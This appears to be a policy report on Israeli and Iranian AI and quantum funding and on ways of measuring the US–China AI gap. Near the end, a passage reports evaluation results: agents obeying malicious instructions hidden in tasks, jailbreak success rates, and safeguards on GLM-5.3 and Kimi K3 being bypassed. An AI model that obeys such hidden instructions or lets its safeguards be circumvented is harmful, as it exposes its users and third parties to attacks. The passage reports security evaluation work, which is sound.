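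Public money subsidises the use of 1,000 of the 4,000 processors, with 70% for companies and 30% for researchers, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026). A company must request at least 16 processors and a research group at least 8, for one to six months. If all 1,000 were available at once, they could serve at most 43 companies and 37 research groups.

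The whole machine is small by world standards. Its 4,000 B200s make up less than 0.1% of Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity, even if each counts as three of the older H100s. In *Israel playing catch-up in AI after two years of war*, Sherman quotes researchers at RISE Israel, a policy institute, who think the supercomputer would have to be 10 to 20 times larger for Israeli industry to compete globally. That implies 40,000 to 80,000 processors. Opponents of a larger state computer reply the Nebius machine is more than enough, because many companies will rent computing from the cloud anyway.

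### The Nagel committee's 25 billion shekels

In 2025 Netanyahu asked a committee under Jacob Nagel, a former head of the National Security Council, how to set up a national AI body. The committee's report, published that August, went well beyond this question and proposed spending 25 billion shekels over five years. According to Globes, 18 billion was for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia processors, 2 billion for developing researchers and bringing them back from abroad, and 1 billion for training in high schools and the army. A July draft had included a 250-megawatt server farm for 8.5 billion.

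Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reports that the committee had no economists and that the finance ministry had not worked on how to fund the plan. People familiar with the committee's work answered that its job was to think freely and leave the budgeting for later. Calcalist's *60,000 GPUs and global talent* criticises the final report for having no cost-benefit analysis. The committee defended the cost as only 0.25% of GDP. That figure is correct for one year's spending of 5 billion shekels, since Israel's GDP is about 2 trillion shekels, but the whole plan would cost 25 billion.

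The committee cited massive public investment by countries including the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Russia as evidence that Israel was behind. Russia is a poor example because its draft budget gives the federal AI project about $106 million in 2027, while Nagel's plan would cost roughly $1.66 billion a year, nearly 16 times as much. The Russian figure excludes secret military spending on AI.

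The disputed $15 billion figure for Chinese quantum technology also appears in the Israeli debate, in a more misleading form. Sherman writes that China's reported public investment exceeded $15 billion "in 2024", treating McKinsey's total of older announcements as a single year's spending.

### A target without a budget

In September 2025 the government created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. It received 120 million shekels for 2025 and 2026, and the government was to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* (2025). Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal to head the directorate. Askal is a retired brigadier general who had commanded a military intelligence unit that analyses satellite and other imagery. Calcalist reported that there was no competitive tender.

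The 120 days ended in January 2026. On 17 May the government approved a preliminary plan to give universities and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced processors a year from 2027 to 2032, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. That adds up to 30,000 processors. Netanyahu spoke of "a significant budget" but did not name a sum.

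The national programme followed on 16 June. The provisions listed in Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) set a national goal of 100,000 processors for use in Israel. They specify no price, deadline or buyer, so private companies could meet much of the goal. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* nevertheless reported that the decision "commits to building" about 100,000.

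| Item | Date | Size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national plan | 2020 | 10bn shekels | Recommendation |
| AI programme, both phases | 2021 and 2023 | About 1bn shekels | Approved budget |
| Nagel plan | August 2025 | 25bn shekels over five years | Recommendation |
| Setting up the directorate | September 2025 | 120m shekels | Approved budget |
| Preliminary work plan | May 2026 | 30,000 processors by 2032 | Approved plan; no sum announced |
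| National AI programme | June 2026 | 100,000 processors | Goal; no sum or deadline |

Globes estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, at $135,000 each, would cost $13.5 billion, or about 41 billion shekels. Globes' *Yossi Shonfeld builds server farm with Nvidia's Israel partner* reports a private investment of about 1 billion shekels in a server farm that will start with some 2,000 B200 processors. At that rate, 100,000 processors would cost roughly 50 billion shekels. Either sum is far more than the entire Nagel plan.

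A figure of $30 billion also appears in the headline of a VC Cafe blog post, *Israel’s $30B AI Sovereignty Bet*, but the provisions of the June decision contain no sum. The post notes that 100,000 processors would also need land, buildings, power, cooling and regular replacement, so a total well above $13.5 billion is possible. But it would be wrong to record $30 billion as Israeli government spending, whether announced, committed or disbursed. Coincidentally, the Innovation Authority gives about the same figure for the venture capital that Israeli AI companies have attracted since late 2021, which is private money.

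### The "modest" plan of August 2026

Netanyahu launched the programme publicly in August, early in an election campaign, with the promise that Israel "will be a global power", according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu launches national AI program* (2026). Askal then presented the details, which Globes called "extremely modest":

- 30 hours of AI lessons a year for pupils in the eighth and ninth grades
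- the return of 100 scientists from abroad, of whom three had agreed to come
- an institute with a budget in the tens of millions of shekels
- a document of intentions for a "physical AI city", where companies could test robots and other machines
- a tender for a quantum computer, with no published budget
- a statement of intent to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia processors within a few years, at an undisclosed cost

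The directorate's budget is unclear. In November the Jerusalem Post was still quoting 120 million shekels, the sum for setting up the office, while Globes gives 3 billion for 2026. The larger figure probably includes programmes that belonged to other bodies, since officials moved 1.1 billion shekels approved for higher education into the directorate's budget. The directorate had expected another 2.5 billion for processors, but the finance ministry merged the two sums, which left an increase of only 1 billion, according to Globes. That would buy about 2,500 Vera Rubin processors.

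Officials seem to expect far fewer than 100,000 processors. Globes reports that the directorate and the finance ministry's accountants would probably settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more for government and universities, about one year's supply under the May plan. They hope private data-centre companies will buy as many as 60,000. Even if all those purchases went ahead, Israel would have about 70,000 processors, including those in the Nebius machine.

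Electricity may be a tighter limit than money. For four months during the summer, the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centres while it reconsidered its rules. The American cloud company CoreWeave had been interested in entering the market but decided against it. The directorate is confident that Israel can supply 2 gigawatts, which it says would meet most of the demand.

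On 9 November Askal repeated the targets of 2 gigawatts and 100,000 processors, along with an Israeli foundation model and a quantum computer, according to i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026). The new institute has opened and will look for ways to apply AI to problems such as fourth-grade mathematics and traffic on Highway 6. It aims to bring five of its first ten projects into use within a year, a goal that is much easier to check than the processor target.

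### Why the state wants its own computers

In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, Askal argues that AI will soon run electricity, water and health care, and that countries that leave it to foreign companies will lose much of their sovereignty within five to seven years. The RISE researchers told Sherman that Israeli firms already depend almost entirely on foreign cloud providers, where they pay millions and wait a long time for processors.

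A national computer would shorten the wait for computing power, but its chips would still come from Nvidia. The government also plans to put its next supercomputer in a foreign country because construction would be faster there. Critics reasonably object that this would make a critical resource depend on another state, when the reason for building it was independence.

The directorate also wants an Israeli foundation model in case Anthropic, OpenAI or another foreign company denies Israel access for political reasons. According to Globes, the state shelved an earlier Hebrew model after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, by which time the project had cost millions of shekels. The national programme has since published open Hebrew and Arabic models, the Innovation Authority reports. Israel, like Russia, could keep running a foreign open-weight model if companies cut off access, so that risk is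 a better reason to have computers in Israel than to train a large model from scratch.

The Innovation Authority takes a different view from the directorate. Its April 2026 strategy holds that Israel "cannot, and should not, compete with great powers by imitating them". The authority would rather see Israeli companies lead in AI applications, data centre components and AI for robots and vehicles, and would secure chips through Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain grouping. This approach looks more realistic than the directorate's for a country whose state budget may cover only a few thousand new processors.

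### Researchers and soldiers

Israel also needs people who know how to train models on these processors, but the Nagel committee counted only 120 researchers in core AI disciplines in the country. Between October 2023 and July 2024, around 8,300 technology workers, 2.1% of the total, left Israel for at least a year, according to an Innovation Authority report that Sherman cites.

Efforts to reverse this have been small. One scheme set aside about 7 million shekels to attract at least 200 foreign AI experts over three years, or 35,000 shekels (under $12,000) each. The Nagel committee wanted 400 million shekels a year for recruiting researchers from abroad. For training at home, Berry's committee had recommended about 1,000 scholarships, but the universities' funding body awarded only about 50 from 2021 to 2023. It also did not spend 24 million shekels meant for hiring academic staff and 20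 million meant for research grants.

Israel trains its technology workers mainly in universities and the army, and the army helped to create the cybersecurity industry. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute told Sherman that a soldier can take a course in cybersecurity and then start developing a product, but that AI needs a deeper base of academic research. The state now trains AI experts during their military service. Each year, about 100 graduates of research master's programmes are to go through the scheme and then join the army's technology units.

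The defence ministry is a partner in the civilian programme, and some of Askal's staff come from it. Methods can pass between military and civilian work in both directions. Askal's office thinks one of Israel's main strengths is practical solutions for use in the field, where work on drones could also help in emergency surgery. Nadav Cohen, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who co-founded an AI company, thinks the combination of defence, universities and start-ups could make Israel a leader in AI for physical machines within three to five years, but does not expect it to lead in general AI.

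This may explain why Israel has a strong industry even though the state spends so little. Private investors fund the companies, and the defence budget pays for part of the training. Neither makes up for the shortage of university researchers, which the Innovation Authority considers the main bottleneck. The 44 million shekels for academic staff and research grants that went unspent may therefore matter more than the missing processors.

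### Two quantum programmes

Quantum computing has been a government priority since 2018, according to Israel Desks' *Israel launches Project Nexus to build locally produced quantum computer*. The national quantum plan was worth 1.1 billion shekels, about as much as the first two phases of the AI programme. Private investors had put about $650 million into nine leading start-ups by late 2025, nearly twice the state's sum. One of them, Quantum Machines, runs the Israeli Quantum Computing Center, which opened at Tel Aviv University in 2024.

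By June 2026 the state's money for building quantum computers had run out, according to The Jerusalem Post. The government wants the Israel Innovation Authority to lead a renewed programme with another 1.25 billion shekels over five years. In July the agency offered 100 million shekels (about $33 million) for a shared centre where companies and researchers can try at least three types of quantum computer. The sum is about a sixth of what the US government spends on quantum computing in a year. No type has yet proved clearly better than the others, according to the Israel Innovation Authority (2026). The operator must offer its first services within 12 months of approval and finish the centre within 18.

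Less than a month later, the AI directorate and the finance ministry announced a tender for a national quantum computer, called Project Nexus. Wrobel's *Israel rolls out tender for national quantum computer* reports that they gave no budget or timetable. Calcalist's *Israel launches plan for a national quantum computer* reports that the tender will probably take years and that the state intends to buy a machine only when the technology is mature enough.

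It is unclear what the second project adds for now, because the July centre already lets Israel compare types of quantum computer. Waiting to buy is still sensible, since a government that buys too early may choose a type that fails. People in the industry told Globes that the directorate and the Innovation Authority are not coordinating, which confuses suppliers and embarrasses possible foreign partners. Cohen also questions whether quantum computing should be a top priority for a country that cannot afford everything, since the benefits may not be clear even in a few years. Smadar Itzkovich, who heads a laboratory for AI and quantum sovereignty, calls the tender "a smart and bold move" that puts Israel alongside Japan and Britain. The tender will be easier to judge once the government gives it a budget.

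## Iran's AI and quantum programmes under sanctions and war

Iran has far less money than Israel and cannot legally buy the Nvidia processors that Israel's plans depend on. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a report by the American cyber-threat intelligence company Recorded Future, cites a forecast that all Iranian start-ups together would raise about $28 million in 2025. Israeli technology companies raised more than 500 times as much that year. Iranian AI therefore depends on the state, which has spent much of its effort since 2021 deciding which office should be in charge of AI.

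### An organisation founded twice

In November 2021 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, urged Iran to become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. Officials drew up a roadmap that called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and a 12% share of GDP for AI.

The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution issued Iran's formal strategy, the National AI Document, in mid-2024. The council answers only to the supreme leader and was created to keep higher education true to the ideals of the 1979 revolution. The document sets a target of reaching the top ten in AI by the Iranian year 1412, which begins in March 2033. Its goals include more computing capacity, large Iranian models and a research hub for south-west Asia. Its first principle is that AI must respect Islamic beliefs and morals. The vision and goals include no funding figures.

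President Ebrahim Raisi ordered the creation of a steering committee and a national AI centre in December 2023, but died the following May. In July 2024 his caretaker successor opened the National AI Organization, which was to carry out the strategy. Five months later the cabinet was still drafting the organization's charter, and in March 2025 the Tasnim news agency suggested that the government might dissolve it.

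Parliament then voted on 26 October 2025 to establish a National AI Organization, an independent body under the president, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025). The vote brought no new money because the organisation was to use existing resources. IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision* adds that the organisation had to write its statute with eight other government bodies within three months of the law taking effect. But the vote covered only one article of a larger bill, and Iran was at war four months later.

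### Five billion dollars, or eighty-three million

The state-owned newspaper Iran Daily reported in *Iran launches National AI Organization* that the new organisation had a budget of "around $5 billion", which would have nearly matched the $5.9 billion that US federal agencies awarded for AI in 2024. Other reports put the budget at over 5,000 billion tomans, a very different sum.

Iranians quote prices in tomans, but the legal currency is the rial, and one toman is ten rials. The budget was therefore 50 trillion rials. Its value in dollars depends on which of Iran's exchange rates one uses:

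| Exchange rate in July 2024 | Rials per dollar | Value of 50 trillion rials |
|---|---|---|
| Old official rate | 42,000 | $1.19bn |
| Subsidised rate for essential imports | 285,000 | $175m |
| Open market | About 600,000 | About $83m |

The budget is worth 14 times as much in dollars at the official exchange rate as at the market rate. Both values are far below $5 billion, which is 60 times the market value. The most likely explanation is a translation error. Persian speakers call this sum "five thousand billion tomans", and a translator who drops the "thousand" and changes the currency gets $5 billion.

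The market rate is the right one for imported chips, and two other reported figures support an estimate of this size. Recorded Future found an initial operating budget of $50 million and an allocation of 3.5 trillion tomans, worth about $58 million at the July 2024 market rate. But its report overstates the value of a December 2024 grant for doctoral students by using the official rate. It converts the monthly payment of 15 million tomans into $3,564, when the market value was roughly $200.

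Two later announcements were in dollars, which avoids the problem of exchange rates but not the question of whether anyone paid:

| Announcement | Size | Type of money | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Organization, July 2024 | Over 5,000bn tomans (about $83m) | Reported budget | None in the reports |
| Support for AI research, January 2025 | $115m | Grants and loans under a memorandum | None in the announcement |
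| AI part of a $1.68bn digital plan | $680m | Planned investment | None; officials were still finalising contracts |

The $115 million came from the National Development Fund, which is separate from the government budget. About $100 million of it was for loans that universities and research centres would have to repay, although TV BRICS's *Iran boosts AI research with US$115 million fund investment* calls the whole sum "committed". The grants came to $15.6 million, about half of what Russia awarded its seven AI research centres for 2026.

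A deputy communications minister announced the $680 million at an investment conference, according to Iran Daily's *Tehran to invest $1.68b in AI to promote private sector role*. The minister also spoke of giving investors security, so some of the sum may be private money the government hoped to attract. The full sum is about eight times the AI organisation's reported budget, but it was not committed money.

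### Platforms, assistants and smuggled chips

The main product of the civilian programme is a national AI platform, which Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, unveiled on 15 March 2025. Its public release was due around March 2026. More than 100 professors and researchers worked on it in cooperation with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. They used open-source software and avoided foreign services so that the platform would keep running if Iran lost its internet connection. Afshin said that the launch made Iran a member of the global AI club. The Iranian newspaper Farhikhtegan (2025) reviewed the reactions of scientists and engineers and concluded that the country still had a long way to go.

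Universities also built AI assistants for government ministers and showed the first versions in August 2025. Farhikhtegan reported that the energy ministry's assistant answers questions from a collection of 800 laws and 10,000 documents. The project employed more than 70 professors, and Recorded Future thinks such work takes scarce specialists away from research.

Private companies have produced some usable software. Part AI has published six open models, including Persian versions of models from Meta and Google. It also worked with Amirkabir University on a public test that compares 25 models on Persian tasks. But of 85 Iranian AI companies in one commercial database, 60 had raised no outside funding and 17 had closed.

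Computing power is a major constraint. Alireza Karami, an expert on the industrial use of AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian models were impressive but small, and that developers "end up relying on smuggled chips and second-tier solutions". The government's answer is the Sahand project, which aims to make silicon wafers of 99.9999999% purity. Satellite images show a large new building near the reported site, but pure silicon is only the first step towards a chip, and nobody has shown that Iran can manufacture an AI processor.

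In June 2026 Afshin's office claimed that Iran ranked 12th to 14th in the world for "AI knowledge creation", according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). Iranian academics publish a lot, and Iran's top three universities have more AI citations than their Russian counterparts. But about a fifth of Iranian AI papers from 1978 to 2022 had no citations.

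### AI in the security services

The security services have used AI more visibly, especially since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) judges that AI made Iran's existing hacking, propaganda and surveillance faster but created no new capabilities. Recorded Future sells protection against hackers and so has a reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes this restrained conclusion more believable.

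Iranian hackers used AI to research targets, write malicious code and compose convincing emails. In one malicious program, investigators found emojis in the debugging messages, a sign that a language model had written the code and nobody had cleaned it up. In another campaign, aimed at Iranian human rights activists, AI sped up the work but did not make up for the hackers' weak technical understanding. Where investigators could name the model, it was usually Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. Much of this activity therefore provides little evidence of what Iran's own AI budget has achieved.

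Recorded Future sees AI's clearest benefit to Iran in propaganda. A group called Explosive Media used AI to make two-minute videos featuring Lego figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu in about 24 hours. The group says it is independent, but told the BBC that the Iranian government is a "customer". Iranian diplomats' accounts, which posted many AI-generated memes, received almost a billion views in 50 days, but nobody has shown how many viewers changed their minds.

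Iranian authorities have had access to FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system, since 2019, along with Chinese cameras and tools for monitoring internet traffic. FindFace can map a person's contacts from camera footage. Recorded Future thinks the police very likely used it against the protests of January 2026, but the journalists who revealed the contracts did not directly verify this.

The evidence is weakest for weapons. Before the war, commanders advertised AI in cruise missiles, drones and unmanned boats. During the war, official statements about missile attacks stressed speed and numbers. By 1 June, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone had identified AI components, although the United Arab Emirates alone reported shooting down hundreds of drones. Iran or its enemies may be keeping such evidence secret, and Ukraine has found an Nvidia AI module in an Iranian-designed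 drone that Russia used against it. But Iran's attacks worked mainly because its weapons were numerous and cheap, which does not require AI.

### The "quantum processor" from Amazon

Iran's best-known quantum announcement was false. In 2023 a naval university presented what it called the first product of a "quantum processing algorithm", and a rear admiral held up a circuit board. It was a ZedBoard, a development board for ordinary electronics sold on Amazon for $589, according to PC Gamer's *Iran's 'quantum processor' turned out to be a $600 dev board*. Gabriel Noronha, a former US State Department adviser on Iran, recognised it.

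The ZedBoard contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. The board has no qubits, although physicists do use FPGAs to control quantum computers. The university eventually withdrew the claim. PC Gamer's *Iran finally admits its 'quantum processor' was in fact not quantum* reports that the university's research vice-chancellor said the presentation had given the media a false impression. The vice-chancellor still defended the algorithm, which was meant to help ships cope with interference in their positioning systems, a real problem for navies that does not require a quantum computer to solve.

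The work Iran has announced since then is more believable because it is less ambitious. Afshin's office has promised 55% of the cost of a quantum communication laboratory, which was to open within a year, according to The Quantum Insider's *Iran to Establish First National Quantum Communication and Atomic Clock Labs*. The announcement gives no total cost, so the amount is unknown. A second laboratory, with a leading university as partner, will work on atomic clocks, which satellite navigation depends on. Neither laboratory is meant to build a quantum computer, so there are no qubit counts or error rates to compare with those of China or Russia.

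### What the war destroyed

On 6 April 2026 an air strike hit the computer centre of Sharif University. Sharif University of Technology (2026) reported losing servers and decades of research data. Its president said the university had spent two years training AI models in Persian and provided services to hundreds of companies, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. The data centre also supported the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The platform was designed to cope with the loss of foreign internet services, but its reliance on domestic servers left it exposed to bombing.

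The US and Israeli governments gave no official reason for striking Iran's main universities, though Israel had said it would attack alleged military facilities inside academic institutions. Sharif is under sanctions for links to the Revolutionary Guards and the defence ministry in missile development. In *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026), a student who worked at Sharif's AI centre says the centre had no military connection and had lost most of its equipment. The student's account and the allegations behind the sanctions may both be true, since a large university can do missile research and train language models in separate buildings.

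Other strikes damaged the Iran University of Science and Technology, where CNN confirmed the location of several videos (Pourahmadi, *Universities become new frontline as the US-Israel war against Iran escalates*). On 3 April a missile destroyed the laser and plasma laboratory at Shahid Beheshti University (Ramezani, *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, 2026).

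By July the science ministry had documented damage to 44 scientific centres and put the cost at more than 33 trillion tomans, according to Lorestan University's *New Estimate of War Damage to Universities* (2026). That is more than six times the AI organisation's reported 2024 budget, although inflation since then exaggerates the ratio. The estimate covers all fields of research and counts only material damage.

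The war also killed researchers and students. Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of electrical engineering at Isfahan University of Technology, died with his family in an air strike on 22 March. According to a letter published by Lorestan University, 33 university students were among the dead. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI or quantum technology.

Survivors had to work almost without the internet, because the government cut access when the war began, as it had during the January protests. Traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels until late May and reached 40% of its 2026 high on 26 May, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). That fits the 88-day blackout described in Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). Recorded Future dates the 88 days from 8 January, but that would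 put their end in early April, when traffic was still close to zero.

A researcher told SciDev.Net that university networks kept some access to foreign scientific resources (*Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research*, 2026). Most AI developers had no such connection. They could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded but would have struggled to get new ones. Internet access has remained tightly controlled since. Radio Farda reports that Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, cut Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100 in 2026, level with China and Myanmar.

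Rebuilding will be slow because sanctions make laboratory equipment expensive and sometimes impossible to replace. Emigration could do more lasting harm. As early as 2021, 44% of graduates in an Iranian survey planned to leave the country, and UNESCO has warned that the war could drive out more researchers.

The leadership's plans now centre on defence. In October 2026 the supreme leader called for greater use of AI to strengthen security (The National, *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security*, 2026). In late November Iran threatened to attack American AI infrastructure (Stephen N R, *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, 2026). Recorded Future expects Iran to rebuild its missiles, drones and naval forces first and to add AI where it can. The Persian models and the national platform will compete with those forces for money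 and engineers.

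## How leadership in AI and quantum computing is measured

Iran wants to be among the world's top ten countries in AI, Israel wants to be among the top five, and Russia's strategy sets a goal of "leading positions the world over". Whether a country has reached such a goal depends on the measure. In spring 2026, American models led Chinese ones by 2.7% on one widely reported scale and by about eight months on another. The United States attracted 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025, while China published more AI papers than any other country.

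### Votes on which answer is better

The best-known ranking of AI models comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores like those of chess players, often called Elo ratings. Only the difference between two scores matters, because it predicts how often one model will beat the other:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

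In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). With a 39-point lead, the American model would win about 1.25 votes for each one it lost (10^(39/400) ≈ 1.25), a win rate of 55.6%.

The widely quoted 2.7% gap is 39 points divided by a score of 1,464. The percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% with no change in the votes. The Next Web also compares the 2.7% with 2023 gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks", which are a different kind of measure.

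Win rates give a fairer picture of the change. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). With a 300-point difference, the higher-rated model wins 85% of the time, so Chinese models have improved considerably in three years.

Votes measure what people like, and the questions are fresh, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. But voters may prefer a confident style or a longer answer, and few can tell whether a difficult proof is correct. Two good models will often do equally well on everyday questions, which pushes the win rate towards 50% even if one is much better at difficult tasks.

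### Exams, and what CAISI found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, gives models exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields. The Chinese model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some and fell far behind on others:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
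| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

In the first two rows both models are close to full marks, so there is little room for a gap to show.

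To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It assumes that every model has an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 14, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. (Treating these scores as newspapers treated Arena's would give an American lead of 57%.)

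CAISI also measures the gap in time, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its comparison, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

CAISI is hardly neutral. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates", as quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its duties, listed under its new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Outsiders can't check its private tests. Still, the evaluators reproduced a benchmark result that DeepSeek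 had reported, to rule out errors in their setup, and they have published findings that favour China. In 2025 they found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but by April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI calculates a similar score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many developers' and evaluators' results. The index puts models given different tests on a common scale, which Epoch fixed by arbitrarily setting GPT-5 at 150 and an older Claude model at 130, so percentage differences between scores aren't meaningful here either. Early in 2026, Epoch reported that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

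### How 2.7% can mean half a year

A lag in months is the gap in points divided by the number of points the leaders gain per month. On CAISI's scale, the top American score rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 58 points a month.

The top Arena score rose from a little over 1,300 in May 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, about 200 points in 34 months, or 6 a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap represents six and a half months. This estimate is rough because Arena recalculates its scores and the leaders may have improved faster recently. But it suggests that the two measures never differed much on how far behind China was. The gap looks very small when expressed as 2.7% because Arena scores rise slowly.

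What a lag means also depends on the pace of progress. If the frontier starts to move twice as fast, a country that stays seven months behind will be twice as many points behind.

### The gap in late 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. DeepSeek's gap was eight months, but the two figures may not be comparable because the capability results for GLM-5.2 leave out the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

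In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the evaluators asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

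Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it is the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, where it matches closed models from six or seven months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months, and partly blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

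Bloomberg Intelligence measured the AI gap between China and the US at 9% in May and a "record-low" 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record", but Stanford HAI had published a figure of 2.7% six months earlier. These figures evidently come from different series, so joining them into one trend would be misleading.

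In late 2026, the best estimate of the American lead over China in AI models is six to nine months, close to Epoch's average since 2023. The evidence doesn't show that China has clearly caught up or fallen back this year. It also mainly covers publicly available models. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, only to selected cybersecurity defenders. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer.

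### A security score is a separate matter

CAISI also tests security, because a capable model can still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks, for example by sending phishing emails. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's rules, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

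Newer Chinese models have improved unevenly. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, CAISI and its British counterpart also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

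Hijacking harms the person using the model, while weak refusals let users harm other people. Weak refusals are harder to fix in open-weight models, whoever makes them, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

CAISI also tests for political bias, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Results depend heavily on the language of the test. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

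### Compute and money

Compute is a useful measure because a developer can't train a large model without it, but it is easy to miscount. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. The American lead is much smaller in electrical capacity, but that measure overstates China's computing power because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Neither measure includes computing that a country rents abroad, as Israeli companies do.

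The compute used to train a single model would be a better guide to ambition. Epoch estimates that American models still use more of it than Chinese ones, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details needed to confirm this. A model can also perform well without being large. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its training data was better chosen.

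Investment is an even less direct measure of leadership. The United States had 23 times as much private investment as China, but its lead was perhaps only half a year. Part of the explanation is that this ratio leaves out Chinese state funds. Followers can also learn from the leader's published work and, through distillation, from its models.

### Talent

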